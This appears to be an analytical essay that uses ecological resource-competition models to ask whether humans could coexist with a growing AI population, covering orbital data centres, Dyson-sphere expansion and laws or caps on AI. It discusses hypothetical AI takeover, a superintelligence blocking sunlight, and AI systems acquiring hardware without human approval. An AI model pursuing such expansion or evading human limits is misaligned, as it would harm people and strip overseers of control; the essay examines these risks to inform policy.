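Launch costs are currently much too high. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, Google estimates that AI clusters in orbit could become feasible around 2035 if launching a kilogram costs about $200, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 today. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips. Launching it would cost $2,000 per kilowatt at $200 per kilogram, and $15,000 to $29,000 per kilowatt at today's prices. On the ground, a kilowatt used continuously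 for five years costs $4,380 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. So launch alone now costs three to seven times as much as the electricity it would replace, but at $200 per kilogram it would cost less than half as much. This comparison excludes the cost of building the satellite.

### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Companies are already trying to move computing into space. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. The concerns included collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites.

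About 17,000 satellites operate in orbit today, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and all by November 2040. It must also submit more documents about debris before it can use some of the higher orbits.

SpaceX hopes to start launching much sooner than the FCC requires. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the first launches in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX said they would begin in 2028 at the earliest, as CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports.

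The AI hardware in orbit so far is tiny by comparison. Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that one of Google's data-centre chips had produced an AI response in orbit for the first time. The prototype satellite carries four such chips and generates up to one kilowatt. It can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to launch satellites in early 2029 that each have about the capacity of one data-centre rack, according to its *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*.

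Rocket launches are another bottleneck. The start-up Starcloud raised $250 million in August for data centres in orbit. But Dina (2026) notes in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that launches will be hard to book once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Google's researchers estimate that SpaceX would have to fly its larger rocket, Starship, 1,800 times to bring costs down as it did with earlier rockets.

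If SpaceX completed Starmind, its satellites would supply 175 gigawatts of computing power on average, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, compared with about 55 gigawatts used by all data centres in 2025. Producing 175 gigawatts with solar farms on the ground would take 1.75 million hectares, an area equal to about 0.1% of the world's cropland, so moving that much computing to orbit would spare little farmland. The companies have more immediate reasons for building in orbit, since data centres on the ground need grid connections, water and building permits.

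The satellites wouldn't noticeably reduce the sunlight reaching Earth either. A satellite that generates 250 kilowatts needs about 735 square metres of panels if they convert a quarter of the light. Even if all one million were directly between Earth and the Sun, they would block less than six millionths of that sunlight.

SpaceX's application, however, described its million satellites as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the entire energy output of its star. This is the kind of expansion that Yudkowsky worries about, and a human company has proposed it. He would say that this supports his point about commercial pressure. But the goal is still only a sentence in an application, and SpaceX has yet to build the first satellite.

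### The order of events

An AI that already collected most of the Sun's light would lose little by sparing Earth, but AI would start with only what it could get on Earth. The table compares the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025 with what larger areas could supply, assuming that a hectare of solar farm yields 100 kilowatts on average, as in the previous section, and that collectors around the Sun convert 20% of its light.

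| Source of power | Average power | Doublings from the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms covering an area the size of the Sahara | 90 terawatts | about 11 |
| Solar farms covering all ice-free land | 1,300 terawatts | about 14.5 |
| Collectors around the whole Sun | 77 trillion terawatts | about 50 |

Deserts could supply AI for a long time, as Bardi expects. But at the 2025 growth rate of 17% a year, panels would cover an area the size of the Sahara in about 47 years and all ice-free land only 17 years later, after fewer than four more doublings. Nobody knows whether growth will continue at that rate. If it did, AI would have limited time to move into space before it needed land that people use.

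A reader of the LessWrong post on separation raised a similar problem. A superintelligence might block out the Sun for a year or ten to get the computing power it needed to work out how to live without Earth's resources. Humans would then die before separation could begin. The author agreed that the transition would be "extremely dangerous" and that it would be best not to build superintelligence at all. The author also wrote that separation would fail if shortages came early, if some resources existed only where humans live, or if an AI's goals specifically required such resources.

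Humans also need more than sunlight. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how rapid industrial growth could kill people as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. To avoid this, an AI might have to build more slowly or get more of its materials elsewhere. These setbacks would come early, when Earth was its main source of everything, and the figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion doesn't include them.

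### Whether AI would care about humans at all

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault is a poor example of someone who gives nothing away, since he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Others answered that he gives to causes he has chosen, so his donations don't make it likely that he will pay for yours.

The objection does raise an important possibility. One reader cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to humans. That might be enough for an AI to preserve Earth's sunlight if it could do so by giving up one part in two billion of its resources.

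Another reader replied that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to give up what it could make by taking Earth apart. There may also be ways to satisfy a slight concern for humans that use fewer resources, such as storing their minds as software. An AI that cared about humans in some distorted way might even keep them in conditions they would hate. So if an AI cared only slightly, humans would be more likely to survive in some form than to keep the Earth's surface and run their own affairs.

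Another reader suggested that AI might spare humans out of self-interest, because any other superintelligences it met might distrust an agent that had destroyed its makers. The reply was that humans would be too weak to count as partners, so other superintelligences might learn little from how the AI treated humans. The reader's suggestion also requires the AI to think such a meeting is reasonably likely.

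Bardi thinks AI will be benevolent. He draws on Ursula Le Guin's novels about an advanced civilisation that helps younger ones without ruling them, and he calls this part of his essay highly speculative. He presents this benevolence as an addition to the ecological argument, but he may need it more than he suggests. He concedes that AI could cover the cloudier regions with panels too, but he expects it not to, because it would do better to put its limited resources into space.

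### One resource in two places

Even if humans and AI did separate as Bardi describes, their situation would differ from that of consumers A and B, which live in the same vessel and persist because a different resource limits each of them. Humans and AI would be using the same resource, sunlight, in different places.

The treeline also works differently from how he describes it. Suppose full sunlight supplies 10 units of light. In the valley, trees need 2 units and grass needs 4, so trees win. On the mountain, grass needs 5 units, but the cold raises the trees' requirement to 12. Grass survives there because trees can't live on the available light.

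Suppose AI can persist on 2 units and humans need 4, with 10 units available on the surface and 70 in space. AI can grow in both places. The richer supply in space gives it a reason to go there first, but it still needs only 2 units on the surface, so it can still displace humans there. Bardi would reply that a shortage of minerals limits how many panels AI can build, so it will put them where they collect the most sunlight. That would protect humans for as long as the shortage lasted. A law reserving land for humans could protect them for longer, if AI obeyed it.

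Living in different places doesn't prevent competition if one consumer can intercept what the other needs. In *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients*, Alexei Ryabov and Bernd Blasius model algae in a column of water, with light coming from above and nutrients from below. If species 1 needs fewer nutrients and species 2 needs less light, species 2 grows best at a greater depth. In a stirred vessel, species 1 could keep species 2 out by using up the nutrients, but this may fail in the column because the nutrients reach species 2 first. To keep species 2 out there, species 1 has to take the light on its way down.

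If the two species otherwise grow, die and spread at the same rates, species 2 can invade approximately when

ln(N₂\*/N₁\*) / c_N + ln(I₂\*/I₁\*) / c_I < 0

Here N\* and I\* are a species' minimum requirements for nutrients and light. Species 1 creates a nutrient gradient of steepness c_N and a light gradient of steepness c_I. When species 2 needs twice as much of the nutrients and half as much light as species 1, it can invade only if c_N is greater than c_I. For example, it can invade if species 1 makes nutrients fall by about 10% per metre towards the surface and light fade by about 5% per metre with depth, but not if the percentages are reversed.

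The same reasoning applies when species 2 is established first, so both species can persist if each mainly depletes the resource that limits it less. The rule for a stirred vessel is the opposite, so the same consumption can give coexistence in the vessel and a priority effect in the column. Still, Ryabov and Blasius find that differences between places make coexistence more likely overall, and that coexistence is more common than priority effects in their column. This somewhat supports the idea that separation can help competitors persist.

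AI in orbit would resemble species 1 in that it could intercept sunlight before it reached humans. A million satellites would take almost none of that light, whereas a complete Dyson sphere would take nearly all of it, however far its collectors were from Earth. The comparison goes no further, because the algae in the model drift between depths and both species need the same two resources. Humans can't drift into orbit, and they can influence where AI goes by deciding who may build data centres, solar farms and satellites.

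## A diagram for humans and AI, and where its assumptions fail

AI systems that stay on the Earth's surface will share its land and fresh water with people, so these two inputs make suitable axes for a diagram of humans and AI. Nobody has measured either side's requirements the way Tilman measured those of diatoms, so the diagram below is only an illustration and uses the numbers from consumers A and B.

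Humans take the place of A, and the AI population takes the place of B. The AI population consists of the running AI systems and the hardware they occupy. It counts as a consumer in the model whether or not the systems want anything. Land is resource 1, on the horizontal axis, and fresh water is resource 2, on the vertical axis.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement for land | 1 | 3 |
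| Minimum requirement for water | 3 | 1 |
| Land used per unit of population | 1 | 2 |
| Water used per unit of population | 2 | 1 |

The supply is 10 units of each resource. Because the renewal and loss rates are all 1, we can read these 10 units as the total and the resource level as the unused part. As before, the populations settle at 2.33 each, with 3 units of land and 3 of water unused. Water limits humans and land limits AI.

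Only the consumption figures have any support. Humans in the diagram use four times as much water per unit of land as AI does, which is close to the ratio of five from the earlier estimate for one person's food and one AI server. The minimum requirements are invented, and the results depend heavily on them.

### What a minimum requirement could mean

R* is a concentration for an alga, but for humans and AI it could be the lowest availability of a resource at which a population can still maintain itself. A land requirement of 1 would then mean that humans can replace their losses even when only a tenth of the land is free.

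Scarcity raises prices in a market, so the counterpart of a low R* is being able to pay a high price. When a hectare costs more than farmers can pay, they drop out of the market while AI companies stay in, just as the consumer with the lower R* persists when the resource is too scarce for its competitor.

Prices would change the shape of the isocline, however. In the diagram, a human's land requirement doesn't depend on how much water there is, so the isocline is an L. But people pay for land and water out of the same income. Someone who needs 0.2 hectares and 350 tonnes of water a year, and has $1,000 to spend on both, can pay up to $5,000 per hectare if water is free. If water costs $1 a tonne, the maximum falls to $3,250. The break-even line is therefore straight on a graph of the two prices.

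The market reading also casts doubt on the requirement trade-off. In Taiwan, a chipmaker could easily outbid rice farmers for water. If AI companies can do the same for land, AI already has the lower requirement for both resources, and humans persist only because of something the diagram leaves out.

### When AI needs less land

Suppose better technology lets AI maintain itself with 2 units of free land instead of 3. The isoclines now cross at (2, 3), so the two populations together use 8 units of land and 7 of water:

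land: N_humans + 2N_AI = 8

water: 2N_humans + N_AI = 7

Humans fall from 2.33 to 2, and AI rises from 2.33 to 3. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows what happens if a law reserves half the habitat, with half of each resource, for humans and lets both humans and AI use the rest.

| AI's minimum land | Humans | AI | Free land | Humans with half reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
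| 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| just above 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | just above 1 | 2.58 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.55 | 0.9 | 1.75 |

Humans lose only 0.67 as AI's land requirement falls from 3 to just above 1, but they lose everything once it falls below 1. AI grows until free land falls to the minimum AI needs. While that minimum is above 1, humans still have enough land, and AI's growth harms them only by using more water. Once it is below 1, land limits humans too, and their population declines. A smaller human population would not relieve the shortage, because AI would take up whatever land humans gave up.

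A small change in AI's requirement can be enough to eliminate humans, but their decline could be slow. If AI's minimum were 0.95, humans would grow at 2 × 0.95/1.95, or about 0.974, against losses of 1. Their population would halve about every 27 units of time, which is 27 lifetimes, since a loss rate of 1 means that an individual lasts one unit of time on average. With a minimum of 0.5, halving would take about two lifetimes. The threshold would be hard to foresee from human numbers, whereas free land would fall steadily towards it.

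The reserve works because humans alone would reach a population of 3.5 in the whole habitat, so half of it supports 1.75 whatever AI requires. A reserve covering a tenth of the habitat would support 0.35, and in the model even that population would last forever. But Clark and colleagues describe populations that tend towards extinction when they fall below a threshold. If humans needed a population of at least 0.5 to keep their industries and hospitals running, the reserve would have to cover at least a seventh of the habitat.

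### Changing requirements, force and law

The diagram holds requirements fixed, but AI's requirements may fall quickly. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, while people need about as much food and water as ever. Two halvings would take AI's minimum land from 3 to 0.75. The algae that evolved lower requirements without a trade-off suggest that AI could need less land without needing more water. People could also lower their own land requirement by growing more food per hectare, but if AI's requirement falls faster, exclusion becomes more likely.

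Using less electricity per task lets AI pay more for land only if revenue per task falls by a smaller proportion than electricity use. If a task uses a tenth of the electricity but also sells for a tenth of the price, a unit of electricity earns no more than before.

The diagram also leaves out force and law. Tilman notes that resource theory can include hoarding, one kind of interference, through the consumption vectors. Other kinds can enter through the loss rate.

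For example, suppose AI's minimum land has fallen to 0.9, and a law then requires owners to retire systems sooner, which raises AI's loss rate from 1 to 1.2. By the formula for R*, AI's minimum land rises to 0.9 × 1.2/(2 − 1.2) = 1.35, which is again above the human minimum, and humans can persist at about 1.78. Violence that raised human losses by the same amount would instead raise the human minimum from 1 to 1.5, so exclusion would begin while AI still needed more free land than humans originally did. Whether interference favours coexistence or exclusion therefore depends on who can impose losses on whom.

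### Converting one resource into another

Desalination violates Tilman's assumption that neither resource affects the supply of the other, because land can be used to generate solar electricity, which can turn seawater into fresh water. If desalination takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours per tonne, a hectare of solar panels yielding 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year could power the desalination of about 250,000 tonnes. Growing food takes about 1,750 tonnes of water per hectare of cropland, so this would be enough for about 140 hectares.

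Near the sea, a small amount of land can remove the water shortage that limits humans in the diagram. This may not help humans, because land then limits both sides, and the one with the lower land requirement excludes the other. Humans would win and reach 9 with the original requirements, but AI would win if its minimum land were 0.9. Conversion favours exclusion because it removes the second limit that let both sides persist. Away from the coast, where the water must also be pumped, both limits could remain.

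The diagram also assumes that neither side controls the supply. With the original requirements, each extra unit of water increases the human population by two-thirds of a unit and reduces the AI population by a third of a unit. An extra unit of land does the reverse. Each side would therefore gain from increasing the supply of the resource that limits it.

If AI companies could raise the supply of land from 10 units to more than 17, for example by opening up desert, humans would die out without losing access to any land. AI would grow until less than 3 units of water remained. If people controlled the supply of land, they could keep it within the range that allows coexistence, or move it far enough the other way to exclude AI. Exclusion is easier when one side controls the supply, but that side may have reasons to prevent it.

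### When AI depends on people

The diagram leaves out help and trade as well as force. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism", a relationship in which both sides gain, but only under suitable institutions. AI systems would provide people with memory, prediction and physical help, and would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

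This kind of dependence can protect humans even if AI has the lower requirement for both resources. Suppose AI's minimum land is 0.9, but AI can't run without human maintenance. The outcome then depends on how much AI each unit of the human population can maintain.

| AI that one unit of humans can maintain | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 4.29 |

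AI runs short of maintenance before it can push free land below 1, so humans survive. But their number falls as AI needs less help, and they die out if it needs none. This is the third of Korinek's exceptions, in which machines need something that only human labour can provide.

Some microbes compete with the organisms they depend on. In *Dependency–competition tradeoffs structure microbial niches and nitrogen cycling*, Xu, Sun and Zakem (2026) model seven types of microbe in oxygen-free seawater supplied with organic matter and nitrate. One type, which they call a feeder, turns nitrate into nitrite. Another, a recipient, needs the nitrite and competes with the feeder for organic matter.

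The recipient has the lower R* for organic matter, 0.017 against the feeder's 0.024. If organic matter limited the recipient, the recipient would exclude the feeder. The feeder survives because the recipient runs out of nitrite first. Xu and colleagues point out that the recipient could exclude the feeder if enough nitrite came from elsewhere. AI would be in a similar position if robots took over the maintenance that people now do.

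A recipient can harm the feeder it depends on. In another of the model's pairs, the recipient uses the organic matter that limits its feeder, and the feeder declines relative to a competitor. In the human-AI diagram, AI uses some of the water that limits humans, so it could likewise reduce the human population while still depending on it.

A recipient can also help its feeder displace a third party. The yields in Xu and colleagues' model imply that the nitrite-making feeder uses about 13.6 units of nitrate per unit of organic matter, and its rival uses 6.4. Those consumption vectors allow the two to coexist. But the recipient uses organic matter too, so the feeder and recipient together use only 5.1 units of nitrate per unit of organic matter. This reverses the order of the vectors and produces a priority effect, in which the pair can keep the rival out if the pair arrives first. By analogy,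 people who own AI might, together with it, displace people who don't, so mutual dependence could protect some humans but not others.

These results come from simulations with a steady supply and traits estimated largely from chemistry. They fit a wider finding that exchange between microbes can support more species than there are supplied resources. *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026) explains that the chemicals one species leaks can be resources for others, so the limit on the number of species depends on them as well as on the supplied resources. Services that humans and AI provide for each other could similarly add a third limiting factor, provided neither could get them elsewhere.

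Chakraborty also simulates the human-AI relationship, with equations for human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a state with little benefit. Domination mostly occurred when AI was highly developed at the start. Removing governance lowered the model's coexistence score from 0.99 to 0.32, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.35.

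The 52.5% would change with the range of starting points, so it is not a probability. The equations also assume that the two sides benefit each other, and none of the four simulated quantities is a shared resource. Excessive governance scores low partly because Chakraborty's definition of coexistence requires high AI development. He describes the simulations as illustrative, and they don't show how much dependence would offset competition for land and water.

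### Changing conditions and the plankton paradox

So far, we have assumed that the supply of land and water is constant. In lakes and seas, the supply of nutrients varies. Hutchinson asked in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961) why many species of algae coexist there on a few nutrients, when theory predicts that most would be excluded. According to *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*, the puzzle has since grown because genetic surveys have revealed far more species. If algae can coexist where theory predicts exclusion, humans might also persist among many kinds of AI.

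One explanation is that conditions keep changing. Clark and colleagues note that growth often doesn't rise in proportion to a resource, so variation in a single resource can act like several limiting factors. Suppose one consumer grows at 2R/(R + 1) and another at R, where R is the resource level. Both grow at a rate of 1 when R stays at 1. If R is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the first consumer averages only 0.67, while the second still averages 1. One consumer can therefore do better in steady conditions and the other in fluctuating ones. Both can persist if each, when common, creates the conditions that favour its competitor.

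Sommer's cultures with pulsed nutrients showed that an irregular supply can allow more species of algae to coexist. *Freshwater phytoplankton diversity* describes models by Huisman and Weissing in which competition for three or more resources makes populations oscillate indefinitely, even under a constant supply. These oscillations can allow several species to persist on a few resources.

Environmental variation doesn't always help competitors coexist. *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, which reports an experiment on water fleas, discusses the hypothesis that diversity is greatest at intermediate levels of disturbance. The best competitor excludes the others when there is too little disturbance, and few species manage to colonise and reproduce while conditions are good when there is too much.

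For humans and AI, fluctuations might favour exclusion. A company can switch off its servers during a drought and restart them later, whereas people can't stop eating and drinking. Stored food and water would help, as Taiwan's rice reserves did, but only for a while. Humans would need an advantage during bad periods or a strong recovery in good ones, and it isn't clear that they would have either.

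Fluctuating conditions in a lake can favour one alga this month and another the next, before either has died out. But if AI's resource requirements only ever fall, the advantage doesn't return to humans. The paradox of the plankton also concerns how many species persist. A lake can keep dozens of species while losing any particular one, so having many kinds of AI would not make humans more likely to survive.

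### When people decide how much AI there is

Algae multiply when they have enough nutrients, and the diagram assumes that AI does the same. But companies currently decide how many chips to install, and governments can delay the work, as the governor of Texas did in August 2026 when he halted data-centre projects pending an audit. Suppose people hold the AI population at a fixed size, although it could maintain itself with only 0.9 units of free land.

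| AI held at | Humans | Free land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 1 |

Of all the departures from the diagram, a limit on AI most clearly favours coexistence. Without a limit, AI would reach 4.55 and humans would die out. With one, AI's lower requirement no longer matters, because AI stops growing before it can draw resources down to that level. Humans also decline gradually as the limit rises, rather than suddenly, so people could see the effect of a higher limit and reverse it.

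It works only if someone sets a limit on the total. If hundreds of companies each add servers whenever the revenue covers the cost, no one decides how much AI there is. The total then depends on the prices of land, water and electricity, much as the diagram assumes, even though people make every individual decision. Unlike in the diagram, the total also depends on people's demand for AI's services, which would shrink if they became too few or too poor to pay.

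Human numbers don't simply follow resources either, since people who can't afford land may crowd together rather than die out. Where the diagram shows a smaller human population, rents and food prices could rise first while the population stays the same. Those prices would be an earlier sign of competition, and they would show which people were losing access to land and water.

A limit would also have to cover any AI systems that could pay to rent or build hardware without a company's approval.
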